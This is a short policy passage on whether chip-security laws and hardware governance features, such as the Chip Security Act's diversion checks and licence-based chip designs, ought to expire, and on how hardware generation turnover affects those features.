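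The published versions of the Chip Security Act appear to set no end date for its main duty to check for diverted chips. Under the June 2026 text, the required studies of further mechanisms would end after a few years, but the duty would continue. Congress could instead make the duty expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. If companies had complied through location reports or site audits, their chips would keep working after the duty expired.

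None of the main proposals for chip features appears to set an end date for the feature itself. In Petrie's designs, each licence expires, but the chip continues to need one. Under FlexHEG, an outdated rule would stay in force until the rule-makers agreed to remove it.

Proponents may have good reasons to avoid a fixed date. Nobody knows when the danger from smuggled chips or very large training runs will have passed, and smugglers could store chips until the restrictions ended. If each chip's end date depended on when it was sold, a badly chosen date would do less harm, because newer chips would outperform it by the time its restrictions ended.

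Old chips go out of service even without a fixed end date, but a feature disappears with them only if the next generation omits it. When Nvidia dropped the mining limiter, PC Gamer had seen no mention of one on the new RTX 4090. By contrast, Fleet Intelligence's signed integrity check works only on Nvidia's newest chips, so a neocloud that replaces its old chips will give Nvidia more reliable reports.
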